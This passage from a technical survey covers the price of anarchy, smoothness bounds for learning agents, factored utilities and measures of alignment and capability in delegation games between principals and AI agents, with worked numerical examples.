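| Cubic | 41.5 |

The loss can be large even when each driver is a tiny share of the traffic. If the narrow road in Pigou's example took (x/1000)¹⁰ minutes with x drivers on it, the lowest possible total travel time would fall to about 285 minutes while the equilibrium total stayed at 1,000, a ratio of about 3.5.

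### Smoothness and the proof of the bound

Finding the worst equilibrium directly would mean finding all the equilibria. In *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, Roughgarden (2015) showed that many known bounds follow from one condition, smoothness, which is defined without reference to equilibrium.

Let Cᵢ(a) be agent i's cost under joint action a, and let the global cost C(a) be the sum of these. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth, for some λ > 0 and μ < 1, if every pair of joint actions a and b satisfies

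Σᵢ Cᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≤ λ C(b) + μ C(a)

Each term on the left is one agent's cost if it alone switches from its action in a to its action in b. The condition limits how much the other agents' presence can raise these costs.

Now let a be an equilibrium and b the joint action with the lowest global cost. Then

1. C(a) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(a), because the individual costs add up to the global cost.
2. Σᵢ Cᵢ(a) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ), because no agent can lower its cost by switching alone.
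3. Σᵢ Cᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≤ λ C(b) + μ C(a), by smoothness.
4. Together these give C(a) ≤ λ C(b) + μ C(a), and so (1 − μ) C(a) ≤ λ C(b).
5. Dividing by (1 − μ) C(b) gives C(a)/C(b) ≤ λ/(1 − μ).

What remains is to find λ and μ. Take a link whose delay equals its number of users, with x users under a and y under b. An agent that switches to it alone meets at most x + 1 users, itself included. The link therefore contributes at most y(x + 1) to the left side of the smoothness condition, while its costs under b and a are y² and x². For all non-negative whole numbers,

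y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3) y² + (1/3) x²

Adding this inequality up over the links gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the bound is (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. The two sides of the inequality are equal when y = 1 and x is 1 or 2. Those are the loads in the three-agent game, which is why it attains the bound.

If each driver is negligible, a switch does not add to the load, so the left side becomes yx. Since (y − x/2)² cannot be negative, yx ≤ y² + x²/4. This gives λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, which *Learning in Games* (2016) lists for this case, so the bound is 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3. Fixed delays and different slopes do not change either result.

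For utilities, the condition is Σᵢ Uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ λ W(b) − μ W(a), and the same steps show that every equilibrium reaches at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best W. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) applies this to competing decision-makers, such as employers, who choose between technologies for ranking candidates and may all end up relying on the same one. Under a condition that common models of noisy rankings satisfy, the game is (1, 1)-smooth, so welfare at equilibrium is at least half of the best attainable.

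### Agents that never settle

Learning agents may never reach an equilibrium, but the proof above used equilibrium only in step 2, to compare each agent's action with one fixed alternative, bᵢ. A weaker assumption about how agents learn can replace the equilibrium assumption.

An agent's regret after T steps is its total cost minus the total cost it would have had if it had used the best single action at every step while the other agents acted as they did. An agent learns with low regret if its average regret per step goes to zero as T grows. Simple learning rules guarantee this whatever the other agents do.

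Let aᵗ be the joint action at step t, and let R be the sum of all agents' regrets. Then

Σₜ C(aᵗ) ≤ Σₜ Σᵢ Cᵢ(bᵢ, aᵗ₋ᵢ) + R ≤ Σₜ [λ C(b) + μ C(aᵗ)] + R

Dividing by T and rearranging gives

average cost ≤ [λ C(b) + R/T] / (1 − μ)

As R/T goes to zero, the bound approaches the original one. Smoothness has to hold for every joint action a, not just for equilibria, because the agents may play any joint action along the way.

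For example, suppose two drivers repeatedly choose between two roads, each with a delay equal to its number of users. They cycle forever through four joint actions: both on the left road, both on the right, one on each, and one on each with the drivers swapped. Each driver's delay averages 1.5 per step. Always taking the same road, left or right, would have given the same average, so neither driver has any regret. The total delay averages 3 per step and the lowest possible is 2, a ratio of 1.5, which is within the bound of 5/2.

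In the long run, the joint actions of low-regret agents approximate a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint actions in which no agent would gain, on average, by committing in advance to a single action. Garrido-Merchán warns that people often claim such learning reaches a correlated equilibrium, which is stricter because an agent must also expect no gain from deviating after learning which action it has drawn. The smoothness bound holds without this stricter condition.

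The guarantee does need low regret, however. If both drivers start on the left road and each then keeps moving to whichever road was better at the last step, they switch together forever. Each has a delay of 2 at every step, although a driver who stayed on one road would have averaged 1.5. *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (2024) constructs a game that meets a relaxed smoothness condition, but where agents that keep best-responding end up cycling through joint actions that all have W = 0. Fictitious play, where each agent best-responds to the others' average past behaviour, also lacks a general guarantee. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) lists its performance in smooth auctions as an open question.

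The game may also change while the agents learn. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers agents that do as well as any plan that changes action a limited number of times, which is a stricter standard than doing as well as the best single action. When the game changes, allowing more action changes can raise the guaranteed share of the best welfare and never lowers it. In a fixed game, the stricter standard does not improve the worst case. For example, the smoothness bound remains exact in congestion games with linear delays.

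### Private information

The bounds so far assume that everyone knows the game. In *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information*, Roughgarden (2014) proved that smoothness bounds still hold when agents' private preferences are independent, but that no such general result exists when those preferences are correlated.

*The power of mediators* (2025) bounds this loss for games in which welfare has diminishing returns, as when several sensors cover overlapping areas. With independent information, the price of anarchy is at least (1 − 1/e)/2, or about 0.32, for a broad class of equilibria. With correlated information and n agents, the guarantee is only of order 1/√n, and in some games the price of anarchy is that low.

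Those games do so badly because of limited information, not self-interest. The benchmark is a planner who knows everyone's information, while each agent can act only on its own information. The proof shows that even the agents' best joint policy under that restriction reaches only about 1/√n of the planner's welfare. The two rescuers with private signals fell short of such a planner for the same reason, and the loss excludes this kind of shortfall.

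### Smooth Markov games

Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, extend smoothness to Markov games by replacing actions with policies and one-step utilities with long-run values. Write Vᵢ(s; π) for agent i's value from state s under joint policy π, and V(s; π) for the sum over agents. The game is (α, β)-smooth if, for every state and every pair of joint policies π and π′,

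Σᵢ Vᵢ(s; π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ α V(s; π′) − β V(s; π)

The proof for one-step games then goes through unchanged, and every equilibrium reaches at least α/(1 + β) of the best total value. If each agent gets only a share 1 − ε of what its best response would give it, the bound becomes

(1 − ε)α / (1 + (1 − ε)β)

With α = β = 1, a shortfall of 10% per agent lowers the guarantee only from 0.5 to about 0.47.

Long-run values are hard to compute for every pair of policies, so Chen and colleagues give separate conditions on the rewards and on the joint transition distribution. The reward condition is that, in every state,

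λ r(s; π′) ≤ Σᵢ rᵢ(s; π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ μ r(s; π)

where r is the agents' total expected reward for one step. The transition condition concerns the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted by γ. For every agent and every pair of starting and visited states,

visits if that agent alone switches to π′ ≥ κ × visits if all switch − ν × visits if none do

If rewards are non-negative and both conditions hold, the game is smooth with α = κλ and β = μν, so the guarantee is κλ/(1 + μν).

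The shared store shows how demanding the transition condition is. Suppose both agents restrain under π, and only agent 1 takes under π′. Agent 2 acts the same under both policies, so the store never becomes empty if agent 2 alone switches to π′, but it does if both agents switch. For visits to the empty store, the condition then becomes 0 ≥ κ × (a positive number), which forces κ to be 0 and removes the guarantee.

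The empty store gives no reward, though, so the proof still works if the condition holds for visits to the full store alone. Each agent's reward there depends only on its own action, which gives λ = 1. The hardest case is a switch from both taking to both restraining. At γ = 0.6, the expected discounted visits to the full store are 1.43 if one agent switches and 2.5 if both do, so κ = 1.43/2.5 ≈ 0.57 with ν = 0. The guarantee is therefore 0.57 at γ = 0.6, where the true price of anarchy is 0.8, and 0.18 at γ = 0.9, where the true value is 0.2. The guarantee falls as γ rises because one agent's taking removes a larger share of the expected discounted visits to the full store.

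*Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids the transition condition by assuming that each agent affects only its own part of the state, as a robot does when it controls only its own position. Rewards can still depend on the states of all the agents. If the rewards at every step satisfy the ordinary smoothness condition for utilities, the bound λ/(1 + μ) also holds for the whole game. The assumption excludes the shared store and the river, where the agents' actions jointly determine one common state.

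Even with separate movements, a good ratio at each step is not enough without smoothness. Zhang and colleagues show this with two agents that each choose a track, A or B, and stay on it for two rewarded steps. The shared rewards are:

| Tracks | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One on each | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both on B | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The first step alone has a price of anarchy of 1/2, because the agents might each choose at random and get 1 on average instead of 2. The second step alone has one of 1. In the worst equilibrium of the whole game, each agent chooses A with probability 3/4, which yields 1.75 on average. The price of anarchy for the whole game is therefore 1.75/4 = 7/16, which is lower than for either step.

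### What policy-gradient learning reaches

In policy-gradient learning, each agent repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its expected return. Chen and colleagues study this in Markov potential games, where a single function, the potential, changes by the same amount as an agent's utility whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Team games are a special case.

When all agents learn at once, their policies provably approach an equilibrium if the policy parameters converge. In a smooth game, the bound α/(1 + β) applies to that equilibrium. With an added term that keeps every action's probability away from zero, the learning method provably comes close to an equilibrium within a limited number of steps.

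Their guarantee for W during learning covers a more restricted procedure. In each round, every agent works out an approximate best response to the others' current policies, but only the agent with the largest gain keeps its change. All but a limited number of the joint policies along the way then reach at least

α / [(1 + β)(1 + σ)]

of the best total value. Here σ is any positive number, and a smaller σ gives a stronger guarantee with more exceptions. The result also requires the potential to be positive and no greater than the total value, and it assumes that agents compute their gradients exactly instead of estimating them from experience.

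In their experiments on a coordination game with two, three or five agents, a related method in which all agents update at once did better overall than this procedure, although it has no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues did train agents from samples, using three agents that moved around a 7 × 7 grid and scored for covering treasure. The agents came very close to an equilibrium and reached a W of about 50 out of roughly 70, a ratio of about 0.71. The guaranteed ratio when all agents share W as their reward is 0.5.

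### Dependence on scale and on zero

A bound for a class of games describes the worst game in the class, which may be very different from the system being studied. The ratio in the six-traveller example of Braess's paradox is 552/498 ≈ 1.11, while the bound for finitely many drivers with linear delays is 2.5. A low bound is therefore reassuring, but a high one is weak evidence that a particular system performs badly.

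The ratio also depends on where zero lies. Suppose Pigou's drivers must all first cross a bridge that takes 10 minutes. Their choices and the 250-minute loss stay the same, but the ratio falls from 1.33 to 11,000/10,750 ≈ 1.02. When W can be zero or negative, the ratio may be meaningless. In a zero-sum game with W as the sum of utilities, for example, it is 0/0.

When W adds up utilities that have no common unit, the price of anarchy can also depend on how each utility is scaled. Multiplying one agent's utility by 3 does not change its preferences, so the equilibria stay the same, but the price of anarchy can change. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) gives a two-agent example in which the ratio moves from 2/3 to 8/13.

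In one social dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, with a sum of 4 against a best sum of 6. Tripling agent 1's utility raises the equilibrium sum to 8. The best sum becomes 13, reached when agent 1 defects alone, while mutual cooperation yields only 12. This change of units therefore alters both which outcome has the best sum and the ratio of the best sum to the equilibrium sum.

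Shilov and colleagues propose measuring each agent's gain over a baseline outcome, such as receiving nothing, and multiplying the gains instead of adding them. If the baseline is worth 0 in the example, the products are 4 at the equilibrium and 9 at the best outcome. Tripling one agent's utility triples both products, so their ratio stays at 4/9. They also prove a bound for agents that each choose one resource whose value falls as more agents use it. If doubling the load on a resource never divides its value by more than 2ᵖ, welfare at equilibrium, measured as a weighted geometric mean of the gains, is at least 1/2ᵖ of the best possible. The same bound holds for low-regret learning.

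The product is not always the better choice. Utilities measured in minutes of travel or in money already share a unit, and a transport authority may well want to minimise total minutes. The product also requires every gain to be positive, and it favours equal outcomes, a preference the designer may not share. If the designer sets W independently of the agents' utilities, rescaling those utilities does not change the price of anarchy.

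### Costs that do not add up to the global cost

Smoothness bounds can fail even when the price of anarchy is well defined. Step 1 of the proof requires the individual costs to sum to at least the global cost. This condition often fails when W is a designer's own objective, or when a toll changes what drivers pay but not how long they travel.

Suppose a tax doubles every driver's cost on every link of a network with linear delays, while C still counts only travel time. Drivers rank their routes as before, so the equilibria and the price of anarchy are unchanged. But the left side of the smoothness condition doubles, so the best values become λ = 4.4 and μ = 0.4, and the bound rises from 2.5 to 4.4/0.6 ≈ 7.3. Chandan and colleagues prove that the smoothness bound is always too pessimistic when the individual costs add up to more than C for every joint action. If a rebate brings their sum below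 C, the original method does not apply.

They repair it by including the mismatch in the condition. With Jᵢ for the cost that agent i actually responds to, a game meets their generalised condition if

Σᵢ Jᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σᵢ Jᵢ(a) + C(a) ≤ λ C(b) + μ C(a)

At an equilibrium, the first sum is at least as large as the second, so the left side is at least C(a). The bound λ/(1 − μ) follows as before, without assuming anything about the sum of the individual costs. In the tax example, λ = 10/3 and μ = −1/3, which gives (10/3)/(4/3) = 5/2 again.

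For congestion games with taxes or rebates, Chandan and colleagues prove that the best bound of this kind equals the price of anarchy of the class. A linear program computes it, and the number of constraints grows only with the square of the number of agents. The result also holds for coarse correlated equilibria, so it covers agents that learn with low regret.

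## Measuring how far individual and global utility agree

The price of anarchy compares outcomes at equilibrium, so computing it for a particular game requires finding the equilibria. A designer may prefer to test the utilities themselves to learn in advance whether agents that pursue them will raise or lower W.

### Why a sum of utilities is not enough

Agents pursuing their own utilities can lower the global utility W even when W is the sum of those utilities. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) calls a system "weakly trivial" if, whenever every agent does at least as well in one history as in another, W is at least as high. Any system whose W is the sum of the individual utilities meets this definition. Rush-hour traffic does so if W adds up the drivers' utilities, yet drivers who each want a quick journey still produce a jam.

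The test covers only changes that leave nobody worse off, but self-interested agents also make changes that leave others worse off. In the shared store at γ = 0.6, an agent that switches from Restrain to Take while the other restrains raises its own utility from 2.5 to 2.86 but lowers the sum from 5 to 4.29. The test does not cover this switch because it leaves the other agent worse off.

Weak triviality does help when agents accept only guaranteed gains. In Wolpert and Tumer's example, contracts ensure that every trade agreed in a round of trading takes place. If each agent accepts only trades that are certain to raise its own utility, W cannot end below its starting value.

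### Factored utilities

A better test considers one agent at a time. Utilities are factored if any change by one agent alone moves its own utility and W in the same direction:

sign[ Uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(a) ] = sign[ W(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − W(a) ]

for every agent i, joint action a and alternative action bᵢ. In a Markov game, whole policies take the place of actions.

Wolpert and Tumer prove that utilities are factored exactly when each one has the form Uᵢ(a) = fᵢ(a₋ᵢ, W(a)), where fᵢ increases with W. The simplest choice is to give every agent W itself. A designer can also subtract from W any quantity that depends only on the other agents' actions, as the difference utility does. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition for teams of language models that act in a fixed order. It subtracts a baseline that depends only on the actions an agent has already seen.

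When utilities are factored, any change in an agent's choice that raises its own utility also raises the global utility W, as long as the other agents' choices stay the same. Wolpert and Tumer score a choice by the share of the agent's alternatives that would have done no better. In a factored system, this score is the same whether they judge the alternatives by the agent's utility or by W.

Even when the condition holds, the other agents' utilities can fall by any amount while W rises. The condition also doesn't cover changes by several agents at once, so W can still be low at an equilibrium. In the game with two meeting points, for example, both agents have the same utility, but meeting at the point worth 1 is an equilibrium even though the other point is worth 10.

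Wolpert and Tumer describe the equilibria of a factored system as local maxima of W, but this holds only when one agent changes its action at a time. Suppose two agents choose numbers x and y between −1 and 1, and both want to maximise W = 3xy − x² − y². At x = y = 0, either agent lowers W by moving alone, but if both move to 1, W rises from 0 to 1. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* says only that W is at a critical point, which allows for cases like this.

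In *Efficient routing of multiple vehicles with no communications*, Arsie and Frazzoli find a similar limit for vehicles that serve requests appearing at random places. An idle vehicle waits at the point with the lowest average distance to the requests it has served. When requests are rare, the waiting points converge to a critical point of the expected service time, which can be a local minimum or a saddle point. If each vehicle's objective is to serve as many requests as possible, the result is an equilibrium, but the expected service time may be longer than necessary.

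### Degree of factoredness

Few systems are perfectly factored, so researchers also use a degree of factoredness. Kim, Chowdhary and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the share of pairs of joint moves z and z′ for which

(Uᵢ(z) − Uᵢ(z′)) × (W(z) − W(z′)) > 0

The formula counts all pairs of outcomes, including those in which several agents act differently, so it can hide a conflict. In the shared store at γ = 0.6, agent 1's utility and the sum agree on three of the six pairs of different outcomes, which gives a degree of 1/2. But only two of the six pairs differ in agent 1's action alone, and the two utilities disagree on both, so the degree is 0 for the changes that agent 1 can make by itself.

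Counting only one-agent changes fixes this, but the count still doesn't reflect how much each change matters. The traveller's dilemma is an extreme case. Two travellers each name a whole number from 1 to 100. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the traveller who named it and minus 1 for the other. If both name 100, either can gain by naming 99 instead, and the same reasoning applies at every number above 1. In the only equilibrium, both name 1 and each gets 1 instead of 100. Yet a traveller's own payoff and the total change in conflicting ways for only about 4% of the changes that one traveller can make. Those few conflicts are enough to produce this outcome because they arise wherever the two numbers are equal or close together.

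### Potential games

In an exact potential game, the one-step version of a Markov potential game, when one agent alone changes its action, the potential Φ changes by the same amount as that agent's utility. In an ordinal potential game, the two changes only need to have the same sign. Utilities are therefore factored exactly when the global utility W is an ordinal potential. If every agent's utility is W, then W is an exact potential.

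A finite potential game always has an equilibrium without randomisation. If agents change their actions one at a time, and only when they gain, Φ rises with every change, so they must eventually stop at an equilibrium. If W is the potential, every such change raises W. Any joint action that maximises W is an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. The price of anarchy can still be very low, as in the meeting-point example.

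A game can also have a potential that conflicts with W. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that every congestion game has an exact potential. For each road, one adds up the delay with one user, the delay with two users, and so on up to the actual number. In the example of Braess's paradox with six travellers, this gives:

| Travellers on upper, new and lower route | Potential | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
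| 3, 0, 3 | 432 | 498 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 430 | 524 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 429 | 552 |

These are costs, so travellers who switch to reduce their own cost also lower the potential. The first to switch saves 2 and the second saves 1, and the potential falls by the same amounts, but the total cost rises by 26 and then by 28. A potential therefore guarantees that such changes eventually stop, but not that they improve W.

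### Agents that act for someone else

Many agents act for someone else, and W then depends on the utilities of the people they serve. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this with n principals, such as people, who each delegate to one agent, such as an AI system. Only the agents act. Agent i maximises Uᵢ, which may differ from its principal's utility Ûᵢ. The global utility W is the average of the principals' utilities, and G is the average of the agents'.

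In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn (A) and a beachfront road (B):

| Routes of cars 1 and 2 | Cars' utilities | Passengers' utilities | G | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 3, 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4, 6 | 4 | 5 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and W is 2.5 instead of 5. Cooperation between the cars might not fix this, because their G is highest, at 4, if either one takes the beachfront, but W is 5 if that is car 1 and only 3 if it is car 2.

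Sourbut and colleagues separate the possible causes of such losses with four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

**Individual alignment** compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. Multiplying a utility by 10 or adding a constant leaves the preferences unchanged, so both utilities first need a common form:

Uᵢ* = (Uᵢ − cᵢ) / mᵢ, where mᵢ = ‖Uᵢ − cᵢ‖

Here cᵢ is a central value, such as the mean over all outcomes, and ‖·‖ measures the size of a list of numbers, for instance as the square root of the sum of squares. The number mᵢ is then the strength of the agent's preferences. With Ûᵢ* for the principal's utility in the same form,

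IAᵢ = 1 − ½ ‖Ûᵢ* − Uᵢ*‖

IAᵢ is 1 if the preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite. If cᵢ is the mean and size is the square root of the sum of squares, IAᵢ equals 1 − ½√(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two utilities across outcomes. Uncorrelated preferences therefore score about 0.29 instead of 0.5.

For the cars, simpler numbers come from using the midpoint of each utility's range as cᵢ and the largest absolute value as the size. Car 1's utilities in the order of the table become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and its passenger's become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest difference is 4/3, so IA₁ = 1/3. The same calculation gives IA₂ = 5/6. (With this definition of size, some preferences that are not fully opposite also score 0, so Sourbut and colleagues use it only for illustration.)

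**Individual capability** measures how well an agent chooses by its own utility, given what the others do:

ICᵢ = (utility achieved − worst available) / (best available − worst available)

If car 2 is on the autobahn, car 1 gets 3 by also taking the autobahn and 2 otherwise. Choosing the autobahn with probability 0.9 yields 2.9 on average, so IC₁ is 0.9. Sourbut and colleagues decided against counting an agent's available strategies, because an agent can sometimes gain by having fewer.

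A principal may be able to steer its agent towards only some actions, for instance by choosing what to report to it. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) therefore measures both how far the agent falls short of its best action and how far it falls short of the best action its principal could have steered it to. In 60,000 random games with private information, the first shortfall averaged 1.64 and the second 1.17, so better reports could not have removed all of the loss.

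**Collective alignment** compares the agents with one another. It measures each agent's distance from a hypothetical agent that wants to maximise their total utility:

CA = 1 − Σᵢ (mᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼ) ‖μ − Uᵢ*‖, where μ = Σᵢ (Uᵢ − cᵢ) / Σᵢ mᵢ

The function μ ranks outcomes as the agents' total utility does. Agents with stronger preferences have more weight in the average distance. In the car example, the values of μ for the four outcomes are 0, 1/3, 1/3 and −1. Each car's distance from μ is 2/3, and CA = 1/3.

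A team can do badly if its members are treated as fully aligned when they are not. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) gives an example in which two team members play a game of chicken while facing an opponent. The team gets 12 if both cooperate, but each member would gain by defecting, and the team gets 0 if both defect. A plan that correlates their actions and takes their separate incentives into account yields 10.5, compared with 9.33 for the best ordinary equilibrium between the two.

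**Collective capability** measures how much of the gap between equilibrium and the best outcome the agents close by working together. Let Gmax be the highest possible G, G₀ the value at the worst equilibrium, and Gε the value at the worst approximate equilibrium for agents with the given individual capabilities. The agents have collective capability CC if they achieve at least

Gε + CC × (Gmax − G₀)

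The measure does not depend on whether they manage this through communication, binding commitments or social norms. For the cars, G₀ is 3 and Gmax is 4. If the first car has an individual capability of 0.9 and the second 0.7, both are still on the autobahn in the worst approximate equilibrium, so a CC of 0.5 guarantees a G of at least 3.5.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are independent. If any three are held fixed, there is a game for every value of the fourth from 0 to 1.

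### Near-total loss with aligned and capable agents

A large loss is possible even when every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and perfectly capable. Suppose each of two agents has the same utility function as its principal. Each gets 0.99 if both cooperate and 0.01 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Both defect in the only equilibrium, so W is 0.01 instead of 0.99. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in games of this kind the loss can be arbitrarily close to the whole range of W.

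The agents' interests conflict here, with a collective alignment (CA) of only about 0.29. But Sourbut and colleagues use the traveller's dilemma to show that even near-perfect CA does not guarantee a good outcome. The two payoffs never differ by more than 3, so the travellers rank most outcomes almost identically. With numbers up to 100, CA is about 0.94 and the loss is 98% of the range; with numbers up to 1,000, they are about 0.99 and 99.8%. As the highest number grows, CA approaches 1 and the loss approaches the full range.

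Small mistakes can also cause large losses. Suppose two agents each choose A, B or C. If its partner chooses A, an agent gets 1 for choosing A and 0 for B or C. If its partner chooses B, it gets 0.01 for A, 0.0095 for B and 0 for C. If its partner chooses C, it gets 0.01 for A and 0 for B or C. A is always the best choice, and if both agents choose it, each gets 1, the most either could get. If both choose B, each gets only 0.0095, yet each has an individual capability of 0.95 because it gets 95% of what is available given its partner's choice. Sourbut and colleagues prove that a game like this exists for any level of error above zero. In many games, though, every approximate equilibrium is close to an exact one, so small mistakes cause only small losses.

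### A bound on the principals' loss

The main theorem of Sourbut and colleagues combines these causes. Write Mᵢ for the strength of principal i's preferences, calculated in the same way as mᵢ. Then

loss in W ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ Mᵢ (1 − IAᵢ) + r [ (G₀ − Gε) + (1 − CC)(Gmax − G₀) ] + R

- The first term is the cost of misalignment between agents and principals. It gives more weight to principals with stronger preferences. K is a constant that converts overall distance into the largest difference at any single outcome, and it is 1 for both definitions of size used above.
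- G₀ − Gε is the cost of individual mistakes.
- (1 − CC)(Gmax − G₀) is the part of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome that the agents fail to close.
- The factor r converts the agents' utility into the principals'. It lies between the smallest and largest of the ratios rᵢ = Mᵢ/mᵢ.
- R is a remainder that corrects for using one conversion factor when the ratios differ. With a suitable r, it is zero if all the ratios are equal or if CA = 1.

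The proof first replaces each principal's utility with its agent's. This can introduce one error at the best outcome and another at the actual outcome, which together produce the misalignment term. The definition of collective capability limits the remaining part, which is the agents' own shortfall.

When both cars take the autobahn, the misalignment term is 2 × (1 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/6) ≈ 2.33. There are no individual mistakes, CC is 0, and the remaining terms add up to 1.33. The bound is therefore 3.67, while the actual loss is 2.5. Even the worst outcome in the table has a loss of 3.5, so the bound doesn't rule out any outcome in this game. It is more useful for showing which problems a designer has to solve than for predicting the size of the loss.

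The theorem compares W with its highest attainable value, which may be lower than the value if every principal got their favourite outcome at once. A separate result shows that this gap is at most (K/n) Σᵢ Mᵢ times (1 − the principals' collective alignment). The same formula applies to the agents. Each car would ideally get 6, but the best average is 4, and the formula gives exactly this gap of 2.

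### Comparing utilities between people

Agents can share their own principals' preferences exactly, make no mistakes and cooperate fully, and still fail to maximise W. Sourbut and colleagues prove only that the outcome is Pareto optimal for the principals when individual alignment, individual capability and collective capability are all 1. The outcome also maximises W if the ratios rᵢ are all equal, which they call calibration. The same is true if collective alignment is also 1, because everyone then wants the same outcome.

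Suppose two assistants have to agree on a meeting time for their principals. The morning is worth 10 to principal 1 and 0 to principal 2, and the afternoon is worth 0 and 4. Assistant 1 uses its principal's utilities as they are, while assistant 2 multiplies its principal's by 5, which leaves the preferences unchanged. The assistants choose the afternoon because their utilities for it add up to 20, compared with 10 for the morning. By the principals' own utilities, the morning was better, with a total of 10 compared with 4. Each assistant is perfectly aligned with its principal, but together they give principal 2 five times too much weight.

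Aligning each pair better cannot fix this, because individual alignment is defined to ignore scale. Someone has to decide how much a gain for one person counts against a loss for another. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) similarly puts delegates' objectives and principals' welfare on a shared scale to measure the gap. Shilov and colleagues multiplied gains to avoid choosing a unit for each agent, but that choice is also a judgement about how to trade one person's gain against another's.

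An alternative is to require only Pareto optimality, which needs no comparison between people. In the meeting example, however, both times are Pareto optimal, so neither would count as a loss. Sourbut and colleagues point out that agents who reach a Pareto optimal outcome behave as if they were maximising some weighted sum of their utilities. The weights might come from instructions or from the rates at which the agents exchange goods, and they need not be fair.

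### Simulations and inference from data

Sourbut and colleagues tested their results on random games. They varied one of four measures at a time and held the other three at 0.9. For each setting, they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each and averaged W over the outcomes consistent with the agents' capabilities. W rose with each measure. Alignment affected W more than capability did, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in such small games.

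Further runs with up to about 1,000 outcomes and ten games per setting produced the same overall pattern, but the bounds were looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were low. Another set of simulations showed that unequal ratios rᵢ can cause a loss even when alignment is perfect and the agents achieve their highest G. All these games had randomly drawn utilities, and the tests of the four measures left out randomised strategies. Road networks and shared resources have much more structure, so the relative importance of the measures could differ there.

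*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) reports a related test in which one user interacts with one to six AI agents. The user's utility at the worst equilibrium never fell below a bound based on the group's misalignment, and was usually above it. In most cases, adding a second agent helped considerably.

An observer may know only some outcomes and their utilities. Sourbut and colleagues found that alignment is much easier to estimate from such data than capability. Comparing the two utilities on the observed outcomes gives an estimate of alignment. Capability also depends on outcomes the agents could have achieved but did not, which agents with fixed capabilities may never reveal. Separating individual from collective capability also requires observing the agents both alone and together.

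Even then, the method gives only upper limits. If all utilities are non-negative and the data cover every outcome the agents would produce, CC is at most the lowest G observed when they act together divided by the highest. The limit for an agent's individual capability compares the utility it received with the most it could have received given the others' actions. Sourbut and colleagues tested these estimates on 100 random games with up to about 10,000 outcomes.

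### Rival measures

Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai, in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2013), split a two-player game into a cooperative and a competitive part:

U₁ = (U₁ + U₂)/2 + (U₁ − U₂)/2
U₂ = (U₁ + U₂)/2 − (U₁ − U₂)/2

The first part is a team game and the second is zero-sum. Their "coco value" gives each player the best result of the team game, plus or minus the value of the zero-sum game. For the two cars, the best team result is 4 and the zero-sum value is 0, so each car should get 4. They can achieve this if one takes the autobahn for 6 and pays 2 to the other. The coco value is a proposal for dividing the gains from cooperation, assuming that players can transfer utility. It does not predict what they will do without payments.

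The split helps explain collective alignment (CA). If two agents have equally strong preferences, 1 − CA is the size of the centred competitive part divided by the strength of either agent's preferences. For the cars, the ratio is 2/3.

*Coopetitive Index* (2025) derives measures of cooperation and competition from axioms. One axiom, for example, requires the index of a weighted sum of games to equal the weighted sum of their indices. The games assign a value to each coalition of players but don't include individual actions, so these measures cannot show whether a particular agent gains by lowering W.

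Participants in online forums have looked for a single alignment score that runs from zero-sum games to games with a common payoff. One proposal is the correlation between the players' payoffs. Critics objected that correlation is symmetric, although one player may be better disposed towards the other than the reverse. They also objected that it gives equal weight to outcomes that no player would choose. Another proposal is a gap score, the best total utility minus the sum of each player's individual best. This score depends on the units of utility, and one very good but implausible outcome can change it drastically.

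The table applies these scores to four games. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The social dilemma is the one described earlier, in which each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect.

| Game | Correlation | CA | Gap score | Best total | Total at worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
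| Matching pennies | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Social dilemma | −0.8 | 0.05 | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| Traveller's dilemma, up to 100 | 0.99 | 0.94 | −2 | 200 | 2 |
| Two meeting points | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 1.8 |

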